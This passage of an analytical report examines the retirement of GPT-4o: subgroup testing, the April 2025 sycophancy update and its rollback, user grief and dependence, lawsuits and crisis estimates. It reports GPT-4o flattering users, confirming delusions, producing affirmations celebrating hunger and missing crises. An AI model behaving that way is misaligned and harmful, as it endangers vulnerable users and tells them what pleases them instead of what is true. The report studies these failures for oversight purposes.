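Testing subgroups also produces false alarms. A company that divides its users by language, plan, disability, profession and type of task might have a hundred groups. If it tests each at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to suffer harm even when the change is harmless, and the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99% if the tests are independent. The company can lower the threshold to 0.05% for each group, but it then needs about 2.4 times as many people in each to detect harm as reliably, so it will miss more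 real harm in small groups. A sensible compromise is to name a few groups in advance for a full test and treat alarms from the rest as reasons to investigate.

Another option is a tail measure, which describes the people with the worst outcomes, but the company must look far enough into the tail. At the first percentile of the example service, the point below which the worst-off 1% of users fall, people still gain 0.01 units. The average loss is 0.76 units among the worst-off 1%, 7.7 among the worst-off 0.1% and 500 among the worst-off 0.001%. The last figure is the informative one, but in a sample of a million it comes from only ten people. With real data, some of those ten would be on holiday or have changed jobs, and the company would have to contact them to find out. Tail measures also need an outcome measure that can capture severe losses, unlike a thumbs-down.

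The company can also choose whom to study by how much they seem to depend on the model. A random sample of 1,000 users of the service would probably include none of the 5,000, while a random sample of 1,000 users of the old model would include about ten. If the company can identify the most dependent tenth of the old model's users, and that tenth includes 4,000 of the 5,000, then interviewing 1,000 people from it at random would reach about eighty.

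Targeting also makes it more informative to find no severe losses. If careful interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen users of the old model found none, the rule of three would put the limit at 0.3% of 500,000, or 1,500 people. A perfect test on a million random users would give the same limit. However, targeting intrudes on privacy, because the company has to examine people's usage to estimate their dependence. It will also miss anyone whose dependence doesn't show up in the usage data. And the company cannot use a sample chosen for its dependence to estimate the average effect on all users unless it corrects for how it chose the sample.

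These findings matter only if the company has to act on them. A guardrail metric is a measure with a limit set in advance. If a change crosses the limit, the company stops the launch, however good the other results are. For a retirement, the limit might be a certain number of confirmed cases in which no replacement works. Guardrails cause delays, including to changes that would have done no harm. Ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would stop about 40% of harmless launches. A company that wants staff to take guardrails seriously needs to have few of them and assign someone to check each alarm quickly.

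### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test can also fail when a problem is common, as happened with the flattering update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favor high-scoring answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

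The new version did well in the A/B test and generally did well in automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

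The in-house experts who spent time talking to the model came closest to finding the fault. They had a general sense that something was off and worried about its tone and style, but none of them specifically reported sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers had been told to focus on tone and style and were given no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

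OpenAI later described its decision to trust the test users' reactions over the experts' doubts as "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. After the launch, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. A person who really had an eating disorder might have given that answer a thumbs-up. Ratings data would then record a severe harm as a positive rating, and testing with more users would only produce more of these ratings. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

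OpenAI staff gave slightly different accounts of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who wrote that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, blamed the standing instructions the update launched with. Both could be right, since a model's instructions can amplify a tendency from its training.

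OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could reverse the update this quickly because it still had a working earlier version. A company that retires a model and immediately gives its hardware to another one can't do the same, which is a good reason to keep the old model ready to run for a few weeks after its retirement.

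On 2 May, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. This guardrail relies on judgement instead of a number, which means accepting that a tester's bad feeling will delay some harmless updates. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and let volunteers try new versions and comment on them before some launches. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

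These changes would make it harder to release another model that flatters everyone. They protect small groups less, because OpenAI did not commit to reporting results separately for different kinds of users. In the example service, a change that ruined the work of 5,000 people could still pass all the numerical tests. The company would learn of the harm before release only if one of its experts happened to think of those people or some of them had volunteered to try the new version.

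## Finding who is affected and how badly

A company is less likely to overlook people a retirement would hurt if it starts from a list of the groups usually hurt. The same few groups recur in research on GPT-4o and on older chatbots. For each group, the company needs to find out what people would lose and why they couldn't just move to another model.

### Who tends to lose most

Losing a model is serious when a person can't replace it. They may have put months of effort into it that won't carry over to another model. There may be no equivalent, or they may be unable to switch to one because they can't afford it, can't operate it or have an employer who forbids it.

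| Group | What they may lose | Why it is hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuned work processes | Instructions, habits and checks built around one model's quirks | They have to rebuild and test everything again |
| People attached to a companion | A particular persona and a shared history | A friendlier model is still a different one |
| Disabled users | A predictable aid for communicating, planning or processing information | Few alternatives work, and learning a new one may itself be difficult |
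| Researchers | The ability to repeat or extend an experiment | No other model can stand in for the one they studied |
| Speakers of less-served languages | A model that happens to handle their language well | A newer model can be better on average and worse in their language |

These groups overlap. A writer with ADHD may have a process tuned to the model, rely on the model to stay organised and also be fond of it.

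OpenAI tells companies and universities whose workflows rely on an older model that they can turn it on for a limited period while they adapt or finish projects.

Researchers can lose access to a version of a model even while the company still offers a model under the same name. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, ruled out studying users' reactions over several weeks because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without publishing version numbers. If reactions had shifted, Naito could not have told whether people had adjusted or the model had changed.

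The evidence is thinnest for speakers of less-served languages. A retirement could plausibly hurt them, but none of the studies of GPT-4o tests this. English-language research can also miss large groups of users. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reports that users in China, which blocks ChatGPT, reached GPT-4o through VPNs and organised their own protests.

### What people posted about GPT-4o

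Most of the evidence on GPT-4o comes from posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. Two researchers read every post and applied whichever of ten codes fitted. About 27% of posts showed attachment to the model, 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% showed both. Nearly 59% of posts fitted none of the codes.

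The 13% is a poor estimate of how many people needed GPT-4o for work. Most of it comes from a code for feeling respected, validated and understood, which applied to 143 posts. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, described gains in productivity or automated tasks. Some losses at work were still serious. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

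People who had an AI companion often saw it as inseparable from the model, so keeping their account and chat history didn't help. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also tested whether people who complained of losing their choice of model were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Software searched each post for phrases about lost choice and for phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of those that didn't. Most of the difference came from 31 posts with strong wording such as "forced", 16 of which also used rights language. Among the 41 posts with milder wording about lost choice, the rate was 14.6%. Language of grief and betrayal was about equally common in posts with and without complaints about lost choice.

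The result suggests that a company can't treat grief as a measure of anger about the process, or anger as a measure of grief. It doesn't show that removing choice causes protest, because someone who writes "forced" is probably already arguing about rights, and a few people could have written many of the 31 posts.

Wu used a much larger sample of 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

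| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's manner and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help or a history of working together | 11% |

Work and attachment are hard to separate in these posts. Of the posts that mentioned personalised help or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. A company that sorted its users into "professional" and "emotional" would misclassify many of them.

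Wu also recorded what people asked for in the 27,560 posts that made a specific request. Most often, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility (46% of these posts), or to keep or restore access (42%). People also objected to routing and other interventions in the model's behaviour (about 21%) and wanted more control over which model they used (20%). Less common requests were for an end to the stigma around GPT-4o users (13%), recognition of the rights and welfare of people or AI (12%), a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement (12%), long-term preservation or a copy users could run themselves (3.5%), and compensation or similar redress (1.1%).

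More than half of the posts with a request did not explicitly ask for GPT-4o back. That share overstates how many people would have accepted something else, because the hashtag they posted under was already a demand for the model. But many of the other requests would have cost OpenAI much less than running the model. Publishing an explanation, for example, takes no extra hardware.

These percentages are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, to classify the posts. On a sample of 200 posts, a human researcher's labels for the main reasons agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five models. Wu has not yet checked the request labels this way.

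Reactions also differed by language. Naito collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes this to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but the sample is small, and people who post on X in Japanese may differ from those who post in English in other ways. A company that read only English posts would underestimate how many of its vocal users were grieving.

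Lai's figure for attachment in English posts from the same month was 27%, well below Naito's 38%. The two researchers searched for different terms and defined attachment differently. Neither percentage measures the share of GPT-4o's users who were attached to the model.

### A survey of disabled users

Few posts say whether the author tried another model and what went wrong. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) asked users about this in December 2025. Its 645 respondents included 359 current or former GPT-4o users with a disability, illness or mental health condition, about 65% of whom said GPT-4o gave them significant or essential help with their condition. Of the current users with a condition, 90% had looked for a replacement for this purpose, and 95% of those had found nothing adequate. Among users with a condition, 64% said permanently losing the model would cause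 severe or catastrophic harm, compared with 49% of those without.

Duchesne and Xu contacted disabled respondents again in early February 2026, after OpenAI announced the retirement. Half of them, 110 people, replied. None of those who had tried GPT-5.2, which OpenAI developed partly with GPT-4o's users in mind, said it met their accessibility needs.

Both researchers declare that they are members of the #keep4o community and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They recruited people through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so the percentages are weak evidence about disabled users in general. Respondents were also predicting a harm they still hoped to prevent, which gave them a reason to expect the worst. The absolute numbers are more useful, because more than 230 people with a condition said they relied heavily on the model, and that was enough to justify a proper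 investigation by OpenAI.

The survey is also weaker than medical evidence. Duchesne and Xu found that people who relied more on GPT-4o reported greater improvements in their lives, and they liken the size of this relationship to the effect of antidepressants. But antidepressant trials compare patients with similar people who took a placebo, while the survey had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of how they had felt before they started using the model.

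### Replika and Soulmate

Earlier changes to companion apps give some idea of what happens after a loss. On Replika, each user talks to an AI companion. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, its maker removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that had flirted now replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 in total. People were also posting far more often, but the share of posts that mentioned these problems still rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The removal was probably the cause, because the share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of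 2022 or after a different Replika update. The counts of particular emotions are rough. When the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad, only 65 explicitly expressed sadness.

The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika averaged 64, higher than losing a favourite app, car or game character, but lower than losing a pet, which averaged 75. These were keen users whom the researchers found through Replika's official channels.

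De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Their mourning scores averaged 51 if they could not go back to the old version, 39 if they could, and 8 if nothing had changed and nobody mentioned going back. Offering the old version therefore reduced mourning but left much of it. In a second experiment, people imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more users and fall in love with hundreds of them. They rated the new version as more capable, yet mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 when nothing had changed. A company's view that an update is an improvement is therefore weak evidence that it will do no harm.

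Later in 2023, the companion app Soulmate closed. Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, gathered written answers from 58 users in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. Most also saved their companion's persona to try to recreate it on another platform. Syracuse University reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

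Banks told Scientific American that these users knew they had been talking to software. Reminding them that a chatbot isn't real would therefore tell them nothing new. Many said they had experienced loss or isolation, were introverts or identified as autistic, and some had few people to turn to.

The way a relationship with an AI companion ends also seems to affect how badly the user is hurt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. In a random sample of 500 posts, 50 discussed the end or serious disruption of a relationship with a companion. People who saw their companion as very human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to fix it, whereas those who had chosen to end the relationship showed a greater sense of closure. A company should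 therefore be careful about hinting that a retired model might come back.

### What the posts leave out

Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's sample, and the 6,270 people in Wu's sample averaged nearly ten posts each. In January 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users used GPT-4o on a given day, which could mean anywhere from 129,000 to 900,000 people. The people in Wu's sample would be less than 5% of even the lower number. More people signed petitions. To Vima reported over 20,000 signers around the time of the retirement, which would be about 16% of the lower number or 2% of the higher one.

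Most users who didn't protest probably adjusted without much trouble, but some may have been worse off than those who did. Someone who has told nobody about their AI companion has a good reason not to post about losing it, and someone in a crisis may not have the energy to post.

Other users leave before anyone counts them as affected. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year, then stopped using it entirely after an update made it distant. This person described the experience on Reddit, but the company's retention figures would show only that a user had left.

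In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 75% of the people who had already left ChatGPT said GPT-4o had given them significant or essential help with a condition, compared with 59% of current users. Part of this gap arose because current users first had to answer an extra yes-or-no question. Even so, a company that surveys only a model's remaining users will miss people who left because of earlier restrictions.

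It is also unclear how long these losses last, because none of the studies followed the same people for months. De Freitas and colleagues found that negative posts about Replika stayed unusually common for nearly a month, but their data stop at the end of February 2023, less than four weeks after the change. Banks collected answers in the days around Soulmate's closure, and Naito's posts cover two days. Wu reports that posts about GPT-4o gradually declined after its retirement, but people often stop posting about things that still bother them. A week of grief and a year of lost work should count very differently in a decision, but posts from the first few days can look the same in both cases.

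People may also misidentify what they have lost. Many users said newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge gave the three models almost identical average empathy scores, between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10. The models differed in how they handled crises and gave advice.

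This is a useful check on the claim about empathy, but it doesn't show that users lost nothing. The scripted conversations started with no history, whereas people who missed GPT-4o had often talked with it for months. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, not the one OpenAI offered subscribers as a replacement. The researchers' company sells the scoring tool. A company could make the same mistake by testing whether a new model is as warm as the old one when its users needed something else, such as predictability.

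### How to measure severity

The best time to ask people what they would lose is before the decision. A company can show an optional survey to everyone who has used the old model in the past few months, including people who use it only occasionally. Questions about concrete consequences are more informative than a scale from "mild" to "catastrophic":

- What do you do with this model that you could not do with another?
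- Which replacements have you tried, and what went wrong?
- How long would it take you to rebuild what you have now?
- What would you rely on in the meantime?

The answers help separate people who would need an afternoon to adjust from those who would need weeks and those for whom nothing else works.

Even a large survey can be badly wrong if one group is more likely to answer than another. In the example service, 5,000 of the old model's 500,000 users, or 1%, would lose something irreplaceable. Suppose the company invites 20,000 of the model's users at random and 40% of those with less to lose reply. If people with the most to lose are twice as likely to reply, the company will estimate that there are about 9,900 of them. If they are half as likely, it will estimate about 2,500. The company can reduce this error by making a greater effort to reach a few hundred of the people who did not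 reply.

Outside researchers would struggle to run such a survey. For Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults in May 2026 to find 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes. This method reaches people who never post about their AI use. But if only one person in a thousand used a particular model, a pollster would have to screen about a million people to find 1,000 users, while the company can invite its users directly.

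Companies can check what people say against what they do. Naito suggests looking at sustained daily use and at how often people return to a model after a retirement notice. A company could make the new model the default for two weeks, keep the old one easily available, and count how many people try the replacement and then go back. OpenAI could have done something similar with GPT-4o, since subscribers had both it and GPT-5.2 for about two months. A high return rate would show that the replacement had not satisfied people, but not how much they would lose, because people also return out of habit. Even if the rate were low, the test could miss someone who needs the old model only once a month.

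The company should interview people who keep returning to the old model, as well as some who switched easily and some who cancelled, because their answers can explain what the numbers mean. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) combines more than 41,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners, a survey of 43 people and a set of interviews. The forum posts show which problems recur, and the interviews let researchers ask what people did about them.

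After the retirement, the company should ask the same people the same questions at intervals, such as after a week, three months and six months. It should include people who have left, because the worst outcomes may be among them. A comparison group helps separate the effect of the retirement from other changes in people's lives. If wellbeing falls by two points among users of the retired model and by half a point among similar people who kept their model, the estimated effect is a fall of one and a half points. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to study what happens when people start using AI companions. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so the researchers first checked that the groups had been changing in similar ways beforehand.

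*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) tracks language associated with grief and loneliness in Reddit communities around 19 disruptions to AI companions. Such studies can help a company predict which changes are likely to cause distress, but they can't identify the people who need help. A community's average use of this language can also return to normal because its most upset members have stopped posting.

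### Privacy limits

A company could find many of these people by reading their chats, but it would be searching through some of the most private things they have written. Naito recommends general usage signals and optional surveys instead. Even usage signals can be revealing, since hours of conversation every night may suggest that someone is lonely. A company that marks the account as "dependent" has created a sensitive record based on a guess.

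It is safer to use such signals only to decide whom to invite to a survey, and to let people describe their own situation in it. The survey should not require a diagnosis. The company should store the answers separately from people's accounts, delete them after a set time and avoid publishing results for groups so small that someone could recognise a member.

It should also promise not to use the answers for routing or advertising. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 86% of current GPT-4o users said routing had made them feel a need to censor themselves. People who fear that admitting emotional reliance will get their conversations switched to another model have a reason to hide it, so a survey without this promise would undercount them.

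Researchers who study public posts face a similar problem. Lai quotes posts word for word, which makes the losses vivid but may let a reader find an author by searching for the text. Wu publishes only totals and categories. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* paraphrases individual cases and removes identifying details. A company could do the same when it presents interviews to the staff who decide whether to retire a model.

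## Checking whether keeping the model also harms people

Keeping an old model can also seriously harm a few users. A lonely person may find comfort in a model that agrees with them, but that agreement becomes dangerous if they start to believe their neighbours are spying on them. A company that counts only the people who would miss a model will overlook the people the model is harming, and some people are in both groups.

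OpenAI did not cite safety when it retired GPT-4o. Its critics did, and OpenAI's own tests support part of their case.

### The safety case against GPT-4o

Critics' main complaint is that GPT-4o flattered people and confirmed what they already believed, most obviously after the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew. Flattery does little damage when someone wants an opinion on a poem, but someone developing a delusion needs to hear doubt, and a flattering model agrees with them instead. The model also generates each reply from the conversation so far, so its earlier agreement with a belief affects its next answer.

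OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of how the company wants the model to respond instead. A frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but replies that no aircraft or outside force can steal thoughts. OpenAI says it is particularly challenging to make the model respond this reliably in long conversations. People attached to a model probably have the longest conversations, which would expose them to more of these failures than someone who asks an occasional question.

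Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI compared more than 1,800 answers from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-5 released in October 2025. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

These percentages don't measure how often either model failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. A percentage reduction also depends on the starting rate, so 40% could mean a fall from 50 bad answers in a hundred to 30, or from five to three. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The result for emotional reliance also depends on a disputed standard. OpenAI trains its models to encourage connection with other people, but someone attached to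 GPT-4o may have valued it because it didn't repeatedly do this. The results for psychosis and suicide are harder to dismiss, since few users would defend a model that missed a suicide plan.

### Attachment as a symptom

Some people at OpenAI saw the devotion of GPT-4o's users as part of the problem. According to Wu, the staff member who hoped the model would die soon also called it "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that it did not reliably behave as its makers intended or in ways that were good for users. Keeman and Keeman describe a fuller argument from one researcher, who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the protests a symptom of what was wrong with GPT-4o.

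Training that rewards answers people like may produce a model that some users find hard to give up, whether or not it does them good. But people also protest when they lose a good doctor or a wheelchair that fits. A company that treats every objection as a symptom of unhealthy dependence leaves users no way to argue for keeping a model.

The company therefore needs evidence other than the attachment itself. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance is a usable test because it covers exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who talks to GPT-4o every evening and has started seeing friends again would not meet it, but someone who has stopped going to work might. To apply this test, the company has to ask users about their lives, since the number of messages they send is a poor substitute.

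### The lawsuits

By 1 December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI had been grouped before one judge in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

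Most of the plaintiffs allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, so the stricter rules for products do not apply.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the early cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The 16-year-old was Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. That history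 makes it harder to prove what caused his death, but the chatbot may still have made things worse, and people with such a history most need a model to respond well.

Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. The complaint is reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people, according to So (2026), in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*. But disabled people also stood to lose a great deal from GPT-4o's retirement, as some had told Duchesne and Xu that they depended on it to manage their conditions. A company therefore cannot place all disabled users on one side of the decision.

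A model may also harm people who never used it. Fortune (2025) reported on the first lawsuit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also treat flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make people dependent. Texas separately sued the company and Sam Altman in October, alleging that the chatbot gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according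 to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Lawsuits can alert a company to a kind of harm, but they cannot show how common it is, because people a chatbot helped have no reason to sue and most people it harmed never will. The allegations also extend beyond GPT-4o. One of the October cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app. If they are right about ChatGPT's role, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

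### How many people show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of heavy emotional reliance in a given week. TechBriefly (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so these shares can be converted to numbers of people.

| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
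|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the three groups gives almost 3 million people, but some users show more than one sign. If the overlap were as large as possible, the total would be 1.2 million.

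To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions and used a detection system to look for matching conversations. It warns that the numbers could change significantly as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a small error rate among healthy people produces many false alarms.

If 400,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90% of them would find 360,000. If it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would add about 800,000 false alarms. The total would be 1.16 million, close to OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million, but more than two-thirds of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI's post gives neither error rate. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, because some people in danger never mention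 it to a chatbot.

OpenAI's estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because many people are in crisis in any week and some of them use ChatGPT. For a decision about GPT-4o, it would have been more useful to compare similar users of GPT-4o and newer models, but the estimates do not separate ChatGPT's users by model.

OpenAI can take a small share of users seriously. It consulted more than 170 clinicians and changed its default model to help groups that made up 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users. Three months later, it supported its decision to retire GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The earlier figures are weekly and this one is daily, so they aren't directly comparable. But if 0.07% of users is enough to justify months of clinical work, 0.1% is enough to justify finding out what those users would lose.

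### What the newer models did better and worse

Many users credit GPT-4o with helping them, including most of the disabled and ill users in Duchesne and Xu's survey. Studies of other chatbots also give some reason to think they can help. Keeman and Keeman cite a clinical trial in which a chatbot called Woebot reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users, who described their relationships with the app as rewarding. But Woebot, unlike GPT-4o, was built for mental health support, and people who agree to talk about their AI companion are unlikely to be those it has harmed most.

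Keeman and Keeman compared three OpenAI models and found differences in safety but no meaningful difference in empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote the scripts, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion, each with ten user messages. The automated judge scored the resulting 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six measures, including empathy, and combined these into an overall score.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
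|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability, including accuracy and suitable referrals | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The newer models were better at noticing danger and worse at holding back advice. The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the overall score is not. Crisis recognition makes up 30% of that score and advice 20%, so different weights could favour a different model.

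GPT-4o's worst failures don't show in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, its score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In another conversation, where a lonely retiree gradually became dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's crisis score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

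GPT-4o had strengths too. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. When a user tried to manipulate the models with guilt, GPT-4o kept clear limits on its relationship with the user for the first six replies, while the newer models let theirs slip midway. Unsafe advice can also be fatal. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. A company that replaces a model because it misses crises should check that the new one does not give unsafe advice more often.

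Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o partly because it was unpredictable. Its crisis scores varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, and they think the same variability sometimes produced strikingly understanding replies, which people remember better than consistently good ones. If so, the quality that attracted users also put some of them at risk. Keeman and Keeman did not test this explanation on users. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but it did not attract a comparable following, which they attribute to few people using it for conversation.

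The study is small, and no human clinician checked the scores. Real users also change what they write in response to the model, which a fixed script can't capture. Still, the study's results on crisis recognition agree with the comparison by OpenAI's clinicians, even though the two tested different versions of GPT-5. That makes this part of the safety case fairly strong. The evidence that people were safer overall after GPT-4o's retirement is much weaker.

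Removing a model can hurt people who are already struggling, as the grief after changes to Replika and Soulmate suggests. Someone who talks to a model to get through the night may have nothing ready to replace it. A safety problem can therefore justify withdrawing a model without justifying doing it suddenly, unless the danger is immediate.

### Routing sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". According to Wu, Nick Turley confirmed the switching on 27 September and said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered a switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5. Emotional topics include far more than emergencies, so a widow describing her husband's funeral or a novelist writing a break-up scene might also be switched.

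Routing could move a user in danger to a model better at detecting danger, while leaving GPT-4o available the rest of the time. It is unclear how much this helped. OpenAI reports 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards after it updated GPT-5, but gives no separate result for the conversations it routed away from GPT-4o.

The replacement model was not always ready. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports test scores for the August version of ChatGPT's default model, which remained in use until 3 October. Only 27% of its answers passed the test on mental health and 51% passed the test on emotional reliance, compared with 93% and 98% for the October version. The August scores understate how well the model performed in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Even so, anyone routed from GPT-4o to the default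 model in late September may have gained little protection. A company should test the replacement model before routing users to it.

Routing burdened other users. A router is prone to false alarms, as OpenAI's estimates are, but each of its mistakes interrupts somebody's conversation. These mistakes mostly affect people who discuss their feelings, who are also the people most likely to have chosen GPT-4o for its manner. The self-censorship that Duchesne and Xu's respondents reported is also a safety problem, because someone who hides their distress to avoid being switched to another model will not get help from either one.

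OpenAI could have avoided some of these problems. It could have switched models only when a user showed signs of immediate danger, labelled each switched reply without waiting for the user to ask, and returned people to their chosen model once the danger had passed. In less urgent cases, it could have left GPT-4o in place and shown a crisis line beside its answer.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

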